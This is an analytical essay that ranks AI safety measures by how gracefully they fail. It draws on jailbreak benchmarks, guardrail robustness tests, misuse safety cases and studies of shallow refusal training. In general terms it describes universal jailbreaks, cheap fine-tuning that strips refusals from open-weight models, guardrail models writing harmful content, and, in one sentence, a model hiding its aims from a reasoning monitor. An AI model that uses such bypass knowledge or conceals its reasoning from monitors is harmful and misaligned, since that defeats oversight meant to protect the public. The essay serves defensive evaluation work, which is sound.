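# Graceful degradation as a criterion for ranking AI safety measures

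## What it means for a safety measure to fail well

Graceful degradation is an engineering term for a system losing capability gradually as its parts break, while still doing the most important part of its job. In AI safety, it means that as people bypass a measure, its protection weakens gradually and recoverably instead of all at once. AI safety measures range from training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests to laws that restrict who may buy advanced computer chips. People usually compare them by nominal effectiveness, which is how well each one performs in the conditions its designers built or tested it for.

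Graceful degradation compares safety measures by how much damage follows when they fail. Suppose two filters each stop 99 dangerous requests in 100, so they have the same test score. A person who gets past the first obtains one answer, and the operator notices and repairs the filter in an afternoon. A person who gets past the second can obtain anything it was meant to block, and so can everyone that person tells.

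Charles Mann's *Homeland Insecurity* (2002), a profile of the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier in *The Atlantic*, presents his view that the most critical aspect of a security measure is "not how well it ..." The US government was buying scanners and databases in quantity a year after the September 11 attacks, and Schneier complained that the buyers had overlooked this aspect.

Mann had just seen an example. A couple of months after the attacks, as he was checking in at Seattle-Tacoma airport, someone ran through the metal detector and disappeared onto the small subway that links the terminals. The authorities quickly identified the runner, who worked at a concession stand, but they still had to empty all the terminals and screen everyone again, including passengers who had already boarded. The delays spread to flights across the country. Schneier said that the trouble with airport security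 is that it "fails badly." Mann lists two modest remedies, a button beside the x-ray machines that stops the subway, or x-ray machines at the departure gates, so that a breach affects only one planeload of people. Either would have limited the consequences of a breach without making the checkpoint any harder to run past.

Schneier came to this view through disappointment with encryption, the field that made Schneier's name. In 1999 FBI agents searched the office of Nicodemo Scarfo, who they suspected was being groomed to take over a gambling operation, and found a crucial document under strong encryption. They installed a device that recorded the passphrase as Scarfo typed it, which let them bypass the encryption without breaking it. This is a brittle failure, meaning that a single bypass removes most or all of the protection. Engineers call the opposite quality ductility, after metals that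 stretch and sag before they break. Schneier's example of a ductile measure was a reinforced cockpit door, which obstructs hijackers however they got on board and works just as well if they know about it beforehand.

A measure also fails better if the damage can be repaired. Schneier pointed out that a bank can replace a stolen credit-card number, but someone whose thumbprint is stolen can't get a new one. Mann also distinguishes simple failure, where a measure does no good, from what the article calls subtractive failure, where it leaves people less safe than before. A national identity card that opens a person's bank account, medical records and car could fail subtractively, because a thief who defeats it gets access to all three at once.

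### Origins in computing and aviation

The engineering idea is older than Schneier's use of it and was developed for computers that had to keep running. *D825* (Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues, 1962) describes a machine that Burroughs built for military command and control. The main requirement was that no part without a backup should perform a function so critical that its failure would compromise the system's primary work. This ruled out a single computer, because the failure of any part would disable it, and a group of computers under one fixed master, because losing the master would disable the rest. The design instead used a set of identical modules, any of which could take over the coordinating role when needed.

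The stock example of failing well is an airliner that loses an engine and still lands. Aviation also supplies an early working definition. In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration wanted air traffic control computers that would run twenty-four hours a day in what Keeley (1967), in *An application-oriented multiprocessing system*, called "fail-safe" fashion. *Design characteristics of the 9020 system* (Blakeney, Cudney and Eickhorn, 1967) explains how IBM met this demand. A typical load needed about 300,000 instructions per second, and each computing unit could execute about 160,000, so two units carried the load and a third stood by. In what the paper calls the fail-safe mode, the spare replaced a failed unit within thirty seconds, and the controllers lost no function or speed.

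If a second unit failed, the survivor could supply only a little over half the required speed. The system then entered what Blakeney and colleagues called the fail-soft mode. It shut out the broken units, rescheduled its tasks, and resumed "operation at a reduced level of effectiveness," taking longer over some functions and dropping some of the less critical ones. This worked as long as at least one unit of each major type survived, with enough connections between them. A dictionary entry for *fail-soft* uses the later term, graceful degradation, for the state of a system that continues at a reduced level of service after a fault. *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (Shelton and Koopman, 2002) describes the principle as shedding the non-critical features and preserving the critical ones.

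The phrase "graceful degradation" was in ordinary technical use by 1973. *A Study of Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Neumann, Goldberg and colleagues, 1973) surveyed the field for the US military and placed the effects of a fault on a scale from no incorrect result visible outside the system to total collapse. Between these ends lie "various forms of partial collapse, with varying degrees of recoverability." Most of what follows about AI concerns these partial collapses.

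One of their cases shows how much depends on somebody monitoring the system. A telephone system in Kuala Lumpur collapsed twice in two years, with serious damage to the equipment, each time a few minutes before the annual horse race. Its designers had assumed that callers act independently, but that assumption failed on race day in a community fond of gambling. The operators were at the track and missed the sudden overload.

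Redundancy is easy to confuse with graceful degradation. It means having spare parts, which can help a system degrade gracefully but doesn't guarantee that it will. Neumann and colleagues describe the New York Stock Exchange's market data system, which ran on one machine with a second as a complete spare. One morning in February 1972, the first machine crashed four minutes into trading, and the second took over within seconds. Staff repaired the first machine and copied the second's data onto it, but by then the data included a faulty record. The second machine halted on that record, control passed back to the first, and the first halted on its copy of the record. The outage lasted 29 minutes and was the worst in seven years.

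Redundancy of this kind also depends on a guess about how many things will go wrong together. In *Graceful degradation via versions*, Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) observe that this guess is sometimes wrong, and they propose complementing redundancy with graceful degradation, specifying what the system should still do in those cases.

Resilience is broader than graceful degradation. It includes recovery as well as survival, and it applies to the people and institutions around a machine as well as the machine itself. If a city's telephones fail completely but its ambulances switch to radio within minutes, the city is resilient, even though its telephone exchange did not degrade gracefully.

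### Fail-safe, fail-open and fail-closed

Reliability terms can mislead when they are applied to security. The designers of the air traffic computer used "fail-safe" to mean that users lost nothing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines it as a way of ending a system's functions that prevents damage to specified resources, property or life, but may still compromise security. An electrically locked door that opens when the power goes out is fail-safe in this sense because it lets people escape a fire, even though it could also let a burglar in.

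Security engineers therefore use another pair of terms. A control fails open if it lets everything through when it breaks, and fails closed if it lets nothing through. Fail-secure is a near synonym of fail-closed. In the NIST control that Tenable's *Fail Secure* reproduces, the breakdown of a firewall or similar device must not cause a system to lose its intended security properties. The meaning of the older term, "fail safe", still varies. Slade (2006), in *Dictionary of Information Security*, notes that security people sometimes use it to mean a tendency to fail open, so that a broken access control keeps admitting people, including those it should keep out.

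Graceful degradation can mislead when applied to AI safety, because engineers developed the idea to keep a service running. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a degraded mode as one that "still offers a subset of needed services to the user." A safety measure has to preserve protection, which can disappear while the service continues. Suppose a filter that checks a chatbot's answers stops responding, and the software waits a moment and then sends the answer through unchecked. The user notices nothing, so the failure is graceful by the reliability engineer's standard, but it is brittle by the standard used here because the protection has gone from all to none. It may well be silent too, meaning that those who rely on the measure do not notice the failure.

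Hypereum Tech, a practitioner's website, reports that most of the AI systems its writer has examined let a request bypass the policy check when the check times out. This is one person's impression, given without a count, but the explanation is plausible. Web engineers learned their habits on systems where availability came first.

A measure that fails closed keeps the protection but stops the service. The response at Seattle-Tacoma kept anyone who had escaped screening from flying, but it also delayed everyone else. Operators who often face such stoppages will look for ways to switch the measure off. In an example from Mann's article, a face-recognition system that wrongly flagged 0.68 percent of the 25 million passengers who used Boston's airport in 2001 would have produced about 170,000 false alarms, nearly 500 a day, and the guards would soon have learned to ignore it.

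Another limit of the terms "open" and "closed" is that they describe what happens when a control stops working. In most bypasses of AI safeguards, the filter is running normally, but someone has disguised a dangerous request well enough that the filter passes it as harmless. No error occurs, so the engineer's choice between open and closed has no effect. Avizienis and colleagues make a related point about their own field, which studied accidental faults for a long time before recognizing that malicious ones were the missing part of the problem. Unlike accidental faults, attackers can look for the weakest component and tell others where it is.

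### The measures, and who might get past them

Six kinds of measure come up repeatedly in AI safety. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also use safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they rate as dangerous. They monitor users' activity for signs of misuse, and they monitor the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before answering for signs that the model is pursuing something it should not. Unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses specified dangerous knowledge. Developers can also try to filter such knowledge out of the training data.

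The remaining two measures are legal. Licensing requires a company to get a government's permission before doing certain things, such as exporting advanced AI chips. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. It determines which models receive closer attention but blocks nothing itself.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, developers typically apply several safety measures as complementary layers, an approach known as defense in depth, and choose them taking into account how users access a model and how capable the likely attackers are.

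What a developer can do after a safety measure is bypassed depends largely on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch the traffic, add a classifier overnight, close an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, alter and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Whoever has a copy can remove the refusals that training put there, and the developer can't recall the copy. Open-weight models can also make bans from hosted models less effective. *The safety penalty*, a post on Cisco Talos' security blog, says that state-sponsored groups banned from AI companies' hosted models moved their work to models they ran themselves, so the bans closed their accounts without stopping the activity.

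The other variable is who is trying to defeat the measure. A novice lacks the knowledge to cause serious harm and needs the model to supply most of it. An expert already has the knowledge, or is skilled at getting past safeguards, and may want only one missing step. A state has staff, money and computers, and if one route closes it can usually pay for another. The fourth actor is the model itself, which may act against the controls on it, for example by keeping its real aims out of the reasoning that a monitor reads.

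These differences determine what the middle of Neumann and colleagues' scale means for AI. In a partial bypass, some actors, requests or systems get past a measure while it still stops others. If a handful of experts can defeat a classifier after weeks of work but novices cannot, much of the protection remains. Once one of those experts publishes a method that a novice can copy, the same classifier may protect very little, even though its code is unchanged.

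### Who has proposed the criterion for AI

Several writers have applied parts of this thinking to AI. Mengesha (2026) comes closest in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which examines the documents in which leading developers set out their tests and safeguards. Mengesha finds that these policies concentrate on prevention, through testing, usage rules and audits, while coordination and crisis management are ad hoc or underdeveloped. Mengesha argues that even prevention that is 99 percent reliable is unlikely to contain every failure in such a complex setting. Firms still invest too little in the capacity to absorb failures, on Mengesha's explanation, because it benefits everyone a little but costs the firm that pays for it a great deal. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file advance plans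 for responding to specific failures.

Mengesha does not treat this as a reason to put less effort into prevention, which by the paper's own estimate still dominates where humanity's survival is at stake. The question is where the next unit of effort does the most good. Graceful degradation in general calls for the same caution. A measure that always stops one dangerous request in ten, whatever anyone does to it, degrades very gracefully but is nearly useless. And where a single bypass would be catastrophic and irreversible, it matters little how well the measure holds up for everyone else afterwards. The criterion is most useful where bypasses are likely and the harm grows with their number, or where an early bypass gives enough warning to repair the measure.

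Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* (2026) applies the term to laws and institutions that have to outlast an uncooperative administration. Failure First's *Why Alignment Is Not Enough for Embodied AI*, an unsigned policy brief on robots, asks regulators to define safety by how systems fail, how they recover and whether a human can step back in. The trade publication CybersecAsia reports that NIST has urged a shift from attempting perfect prevention to continuous adversarial testing, regular updates and operational resilience. Educated Guesswork (2026), a working draft on AI security policy, aims to distinguish measures likely to be effective from those likely to be ineffective or even harmful. This is close to Schneier's two questions about any proposal: what problem it solves, and what problems it causes, especially when it fails.

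A brief web search found no published ranking of AI safety measures by how they fail. The search did not cover the preprint archives, where much AI research first appears, so one may exist.

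## How to measure the way a measure fails

Comparing safety measures by how they fail requires describing the states between working as designed and not working at all, and a curve is a simple way to do so. Let x be how far people have bypassed a measure, from 0, where it works as it did in testing, to 1, where it protects nobody. Let H(x) be the harm that occurs over a fixed period, such as a year, at that level of bypass. Nominal effectiveness is the point at x = 0, and graceful degradation concerns the rest of the curve. A measure degrades gracefully if H rises slowly as x grows and its operator can push x back down before the harm becomes permanent. In a brittle failure, H stays low until a small increase in x takes it most of the way to H(1).

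Harm can be measured in deaths, in money or, as a stand-in, by the number of dangerous requests that succeed. The unit of x is harder to choose. It could be the hours of skilled work that attackers have put in, or the number of working methods they have found. The two units can produce curves of different shapes for the same measure. If an expert takes six weeks to defeat a classifier, but the resulting method works for every dangerous request, the classifier looks sturdy on a scale of hours and brittle on a scale of methods.

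Researchers who attack image classifiers and spam filters have drawn similar curves for years. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of that field, calls them security evaluation curves. They plot a system's accuracy against the strength of an attack, such as how much the attacker may alter a picture. The review compares two hypothetical classifiers. The one that is more accurate on unaltered inputs loses accuracy faster as the attack gets stronger, so someone who expects attacks may reasonably choose the other. The review also describes a real vision system, which a humanoid robot used to sort pictures into 28 kinds of object. A defense that rejected unfamiliar-looking pictures helped only against slight alterations and caused some extra mistakes on ordinary pictures.

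Such a curve is reliable only if the attack used to draw it is strong. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that if a system still classifies some images correctly after very heavy alteration, the attack may have been weak and the result too optimistic. On this view, a security evaluation should establish when a defense fails. The same doubt applies to any AI safeguard that seems to degrade gracefully in its developer's own tests.

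### The five questions

Nobody has a full harm curve for a real safeguard, but an evaluator can get a rougher picture by asking how large a failure is, how far it spreads, how visible it is, how it can be repaired, and what side effects it has.

The size of a failure is the harm that one bypass allows. A jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, may produce a vague paragraph or a usable plan, and a test that only counts refusals does not distinguish between them. Size seems to go with brittleness, which is how much a model's safety falls under pressure. *How Brittle is Agent Safety* (2025), a study of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), found that the most brittle models also did the most harm when they failed to refuse. Capability did not determine whether a model was brittle. Of the two most capable models, both versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B,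 one was robustly safe and the other was brittle.

Spread is how far one bypass reaches, to other people and to other tasks. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behavior, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviors and spreads fastest when an unskilled person can apply it to any question. Anthropic has proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that mostly covers size and spread. Quartz (2026) lists its axes as capability gain, the breadth of that gain, ease of weaponization and discoverability.

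Visibility is whether the people who rely on a measure notice that it has failed, and how soon. Repair covers how fast the operator can restore the protection and whether anyone can undo the harm already done. A developer may be able to retrain a classifier in a day, but cannot retrieve instructions for a weapon from someone who has saved them.

Side effects are new harms that come from the failure or from the response to it. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts that in June 2026, reports of a jailbreak in Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 led to a US government order, and the company then cut off all public access. The cutoff also affected people who had never attempted a jailbreak.

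Each question corresponds to a feature of the curve. Size and spread determine how steeply H rises. Visibility and repair determine how long the system stays at a high x. Side effects can raise the right-hand end above the harm that would have occurred with no measure. Mann's article on Schneier called this subtractive failure.

### A worked example

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to get dangerous help from a chatbot, and its developer must choose between two safety measures. Measure A lets 10 attempts through until a way to bypass it spreads, and then it lets through all 1,000. Measure B lets through 100, rising to 280 once a way to bypass it spreads. In a test done before any bypass spreads, A scores higher, blocking 99 percent of attempts while B blocks 90 percent.

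Let p be the chance that a method spreads. Assume for now that this chance is the same for both measures, that the method works for the whole year, and that every successful attempt does equal harm. The expected number of successes is then:

A: 10(1 − p) + 1,000p = 10 + 990p

B: 100(1 − p) + 280p = 100 + 180p

B has the lower expected harm when 10 + 990p > 100 + 180p, which simplifies to p > 1/9, or about 11 percent. When p is 1/9, each measure lets through 120 attempts on average. When p is 1/2, A lets through an average of 505 and B an average of 190.

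Comparing the harm from each wrong choice gives the same answer. B allows 90 more successes than A if no method spreads, but 720 fewer if one does. Since 720 is eight times 90, B is the better choice unless the odds against a method spreading are longer than eight to one.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the developer repairs the failure. Let f be the share of the year's attempts made while the method works, and suppose the developer would fix either measure equally fast. B is then better only if p × f exceeds 1/9. Even if the method is certain to spread, A is better as long as the developer blocks it within about 40 days. If the failure goes unnoticed, f moves toward 1 and A loses this advantage.

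One measure may also be easier to defeat than the other. If a method of defeating measure A has chance a of spreading, and a method of defeating measure B has chance b, expected harm is lower with B whenever a is greater than (1 + 2b)/11. Even if the method for defeating B were certain to spread, B would still be the better choice once a passed 3/11, or about 27 percent. Running A and B one behind the other would change these results by an amount that depends on whether the same method defeats both.

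One in nine is an easy figure to reach. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute says that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although the expert time needed to find them is rising for some models and categories. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, puts the time at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The institute's staff are skilled, and a method that they report privately does not spread. But it looks close to certain that a method exists for most systems, so the main unknowns are publication and repair.

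### How well test scores predict failure

This arithmetic matters mainly because the measures with the best scores often don't degrade most gracefully. That is what the evidence suggests for guardrail models, which are safety classifiers that a developer can place in front of a chatbot.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models, most of them from large companies, on the same 1,445 prompts. Young measured how often each model correctly blocked or passed them. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, at 85.3 percent, but its accuracy fell from 91.0 percent on the public prompts to 33.8 percent on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell least, from 56.2 to 49.7 percent. Young suspects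 that some models were trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the test cannot prove it.

Part of the reported fall comes from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the two sets. Of the 1,300 public prompts, 500 were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a model that lets nearly everything through scores much better on the public set. This explains almost all of the 26-point fall that Young reports for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B. The published totals imply that it caught about a fifth of the harmful public prompts and between 19 and 27 percent of the harmful new ones. The different mix does not explain Qwen3Guard's fall, because by the same arithmetic that model caught about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts and at most 36 percent of the harmful new ones.

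The new prompts are a small sample and lean toward styles of attack that Young expected to work. The 33.8 percent figure is therefore a sign that the model has a large blind spot, but not a good estimate of its accuracy in use.

Young concludes that the ability to handle new prompts should be the primary standard for guardrails, ahead of overall accuracy. The method used for A and B supports a weaker conclusion, that the better choice depends on the share of prompts that are new, so a buyer needs an estimate of that share as well as both scores. On Young's scores, Qwen3Guard stays ahead of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B until about 69 percent of prompts are new, because the Granite model scores so low on familiar ones. The larger Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, which scored 84.8 percent on familiar prompts and 46.9 percent on new ones, overtakes Qwen3Guard when about 32 percent of prompts are new.

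Young also found that two guardrail models sometimes stopped classifying prompts and wrote the harmful material themselves. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6 percent of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the model whose accuracy had fallen least, did it in 11.1 percent. These rates come from an automated search, and Young checked only a sample by hand. A guardrail that writes the answer to a dangerous request is worse than one that fails to flag it, but an accuracy score counts both as the same kind of error.

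General capability is no better a guide. Davies reports that scores on capability tests account for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks.

### Existing measures of degradation

The most direct measure of degradation is the Resilience Gap from MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks. It is the share of a model's answers that are safe when requests are plain, minus the share that are safe after testers have rewritten the same requests as jailbreaks. In the worked example, A would have a gap of 99 percentage points and B a gap of 18.

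*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applied the measure to eight open-weight models. It tested them on 264 plain requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and on versions of those requests rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08 percent on the plain requests to 18.65 percent on the rewritten ones, an average gap of 7.57 points.

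The averages don't show that the models lost the most protection on the subjects where nominal effectiveness was highest. On plain requests, the models were safest on violent crime, with 1.56 percent unsafe answers, and on weapons of mass harm, with 3.65 percent. Under attack, these rose to 16.67 and 17.85 percent, the two largest increases. Unsafe answers to requests for sexual content, the worst category on plain requests, fell slightly, from 20.31 to 17.67 percent. The gravest subjects therefore lost most of their strong protection, and all eleven subjects ended up within eight points of each other. Maple and colleagues explain that models have the most refusals to lose on the subjects they refuse most often. The starting figures rest on few unsafe answers, since 1.56 percent of 192 is three.

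The judging is another source of doubt. Maple and colleagues used AI models as judges and checked them against human labels. The judges passed 16.4 percent of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9 percent of the safe answers as unsafe. At those error rates, the measured share of unsafe answers across the benchmark would be at least 37.9 percent, yet it was 18.65 percent even under attack. The labeled answers must therefore have been harder to judge than the benchmark's answers as a whole, so the judges' error rates on them can't be used to correct the gap.

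A model can also have a small gap without being robust. Undated figures from MLCommons show that none of 39 models did as well under jailbreaks as on its ordinary safety rating. In the October 2026 benchmark, however, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may be robust, but Maple and colleagues note that the models may not have understood the rewritten requests, or the judges may not have understood the answers. A model that is unsafe even without an attack can also have a small gap, so the benchmark grades models on their unsafe answers and reports the gap beside the grade.

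The gap is also an average over attacks, but an attacker can pick the best one available. The most effective category of jailbreak produced unsafe answers 35.7 percent of the time, while four others did so only 12.0 to 14.9 percent of the time. Once people learn which category works, the average understates how often they can get unsafe answers. The benchmark also sends each request once, in a single message, so it doesn't measure whether a developer would notice an attack or how quickly the developer could respond.

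In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose testing a model both with and without its safeguards. The pre-mitigation evaluation uses a version of the model that refuses nothing, to approximate the harm if every safeguard fails. The post-mitigation evaluation tests the model with its safeguards on. They treat the post-mitigation result as a lower bound on what an adversary could do, because nobody can try every attack.

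Test results for a model with its refusals intact can mislead without results for the same model with its refusals defeated, and vice versa. Suppose two models refuse every dangerous request in testing. If one has no dangerous knowledge, people who defeat its refusals gain nothing, and Bowen and colleagues would consider it for release as an open-weight model. If the other could help someone build a weapon, only its refusals prevent it from doing so, and its developer should keep it hosted and guard the parameters against theft. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely published both kinds of result, though OpenAI's report on its o1 model was a good exception. Even together, the two results don't show how safety declines as the refusals are gradually weakened.

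### From the effort of a bypass to expected harm

The most complete attempt to work out that shape is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) write one for a hypothetical developer whose chatbot could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here means someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

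The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to the harm. A red team, people the developer pays to attack the safeguards, then tries to get the requests answered. The developer plots the number of requests each tester gets answered against the time spent, and grades every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model would be without safeguards. Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and counts the time they would have lost as time spent.

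These plots then go into a model of how attackers behave. Without safeguards, a novice who makes r requests at a rate of Q a day needs r/Q days, and by then has a certain chance of success. Safeguards add E(r) days of evasion, so the novice reaches the same chance only after r/Q + E(r) days. Suppose a plan takes 50 requests at one every two days, or 100 days in all. If each request also costs two days of evasion, the plan takes 200 days, and some novices will give up. The expected harm in a year is

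a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage if one succeeds, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests t days, and f(t) describes how likely a novice is to invest that long. Subtracting the same quantity for a world without the chatbot gives the harm that the chatbot adds. In effect this is a harm curve with hours of evasion along the bottom, together with an estimate of how many people will go how far along it.

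Clymer and colleagues also simulate a brittle failure, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the chatbot then helps everyone as freely as if it had no safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, because novices need a long time to complete their attempts. The developer has promised to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it acts in time. If these numbers were right, a total collapse of the safeguards would be tolerable, provided the developer noticed it quickly.

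The numbers are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It suits only slow harms. If a jailbreak let someone do great damage within days, a month would be too long, and they leave such cases as an open problem. They also assume that the release of a jailbreak does not change how many people try or when they start, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak makes the news. Spotting a jailbreak depends on the red team, which keeps searching after release, including on social media and black markets, but could miss a method that a group kept private. The calculation also leaves out the burden on ordinary users of restricting access.

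According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers have begun similar work by combining data on how much effort a bypass takes with expert estimates of how many adversaries exist and how much time they would invest.

### Objections

Ranking measures by graceful degradation may be the same as ranking them by expected harm. In the worked example, B ranks higher once p exceeds one in nine because its expected harm is then lower, and the derivation never uses the concept of graceful degradation. Someone who knew the whole curve, and the probability of ending up at each point on it, could calculate expected harm without considering whether a measure fails gracefully.

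In theory this is largely right. The criterion is useful because nobody knows those chances, which depend on people who look for the worst point on the curve and change their methods when the defense changes. Testers can estimate how much protection remains after a bypass much more easily than how likely the bypass is. A developer who doesn't know whether p is 2 or 60 percent still knows that A risks 720 extra successes and B risks 90. The five questions also cover quantities that a quick estimate of expected harm tends to omit, especially the time before anyone notices the failure. The one real difference in principle is that a society may accept somewhat more harm on average to avoid a year in which all 1,000 attempts succeed, and expected harm doesn't reflect that preference.

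A more troubling objection is that gradual failure can hide damage until people accept it as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, engineers and managers judged the damage to be an acceptable risk, and they came to expect it. The physician Richard Cook argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems are always partly broken and keep running because of their backups and the people who work around the faults. If Cook is right, x is rarely 0 in practice, and nominal effectiveness describes a condition that a deployed system may never be in.

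Measure B is open to this objection. Its operators see 100 failures in an ordinary year. If they saw 130, they might blame chance, and if they saw 160, they might blame a busy season. If failures under measure A rose from 10 to 1,000, someone would probably look for the cause.

Part of the reply is that suddenness and visibility are separate. A small group can keep a universal jailbreak private for months, so that A has failed completely for that group while the overall count has hardly moved. A failure that nobody notices does badly on visibility, however gradual it is, so it doesn't qualify as graceful. But that answer relies on the definition, and the practical worry remains because slow changes are harder to see. Operators can guard against this by setting a limit in advance and committing to act when they reach it, as the developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case does. Vaughan's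 history suggests that someone else should control the limit, since the people at NASA who kept accepting the damage also had to get the shuttle launched.

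## Refusals trained into a model

Unlike a classifier or an account ban, refusal training changes the model's parameters, so anyone who downloads the model also gets the refusals.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A developer first trains the model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, after which it can continue almost any kind of document, including instructions for making a poison. The developer then trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, by giving it refusals to imitate or rewarding it for refusing, and adjusts the parameters until a refusal becomes the likely answer. This does not delete what the model already knew. According to *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), that is why people who hold the parameters can remove the refusals so easily. The paper also tested methods for removing the knowledge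 itself, but none met all of its requirements.

### Why refusals are shallow

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment. They tested two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, on 330 harmful requests. The refusal-trained Llama model began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize." Versions of Llama and Gemma without refusal training gave harmful answers to 68.6 and 85.4 percent of the requests. When Qi and colleagues began these versions' answers with the opening words of a refusal, the harmful share fell to between 1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the words.

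A model can therefore look safe in testing after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. When the trained models' answers began in some other way, the rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to more than half. This failure is brittle because the safety of the whole answer depended on its opening.

Ordinary refusal training gives a model almost no practice at stopping after it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then switch to a refusal. A model trained by reward learns from its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful one.

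*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller explanation. Autoregressive consistency is the paper's term for a language model's tendency to continue a text in the way it began. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. After the words "I cannot fulfill", even a model without refusal training predicts the rest of the refusal fairly well, so training on those later words changes it little.

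In the mathematical version of this argument, the model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε once the refusal is under way. The gradient, which measures how much a small change in the parameters would change the model's predictions, is then smaller than

C√(2ε)

where C is a limit on how strongly the parameters affect the scores behind those predictions. If ε is 0.02, the gradient is less than a fifth of C, and it shrinks toward zero as the model becomes certain.

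Real models are much less certain than this. Lyu and colleagues found that the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but they count values around 0.5 as high because many wordings would continue a refusal equally well. At 0.5 the formula gives a limit too loose to be useful, and they claim only that the measurements support a softer form of their assumption. Their account also predicts that an answer can turn harmful long after a proper refusal has begun, which they confirmed on two small chat models. When harmful text appeared partway through a refusal, the models gave a harmful answer more than 75 percent of the time.

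### Repairing a hosted model and stripping an open one

When people get past a hosted model's refusals, its developer can train the model on those cases and replace the version everyone uses. Hosting doesn't prevent all tampering. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed a closed model's protections through a service that let customers retrain it. But the developer can screen what customers submit to such a service, or shut it down.

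The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, and modest further training is enough to remove the refusals. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests, six small updates to the parameters of Llama 2's chat model raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. *MAIAM* also cites a 2023 experiment that undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing.

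Removing refusals was still cheap in 2026, for far more capable models. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an independent evaluation, submitted in April 2026, of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The evaluators cut the model's refusals from 100 percent to 5 percent with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, and the model kept its core capabilities.

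In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement of how much ability a model loses in the process. They subjected 21 open-weight models, five with added defenses, to nine kinds of tampering. For each combination, they searched for the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general-knowledge test. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how far the answers complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing the answers were. Every model scored above 0.74. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, but preliminary tests on two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93.

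The limit on lost ability matters because careless tampering can produce a model that answers every dangerous question but is of little practical use. When the search ran without the limit, Qwen3-8B reached its highest harmfulness score, but its general-knowledge score fell from 59 to 18 percent.

### What a bypass releases

A jailbreak can also produce bad answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how bad. Judging whether instructions for a bomb are correct takes expertise, so they made models refuse questions with known answers, in biology and mathematics, and then marked the answers that jailbreaks extracted. They defined the jailbreak tax as

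(original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

where the original accuracy is that of the model before they taught it to refuse, and the jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that it answered.

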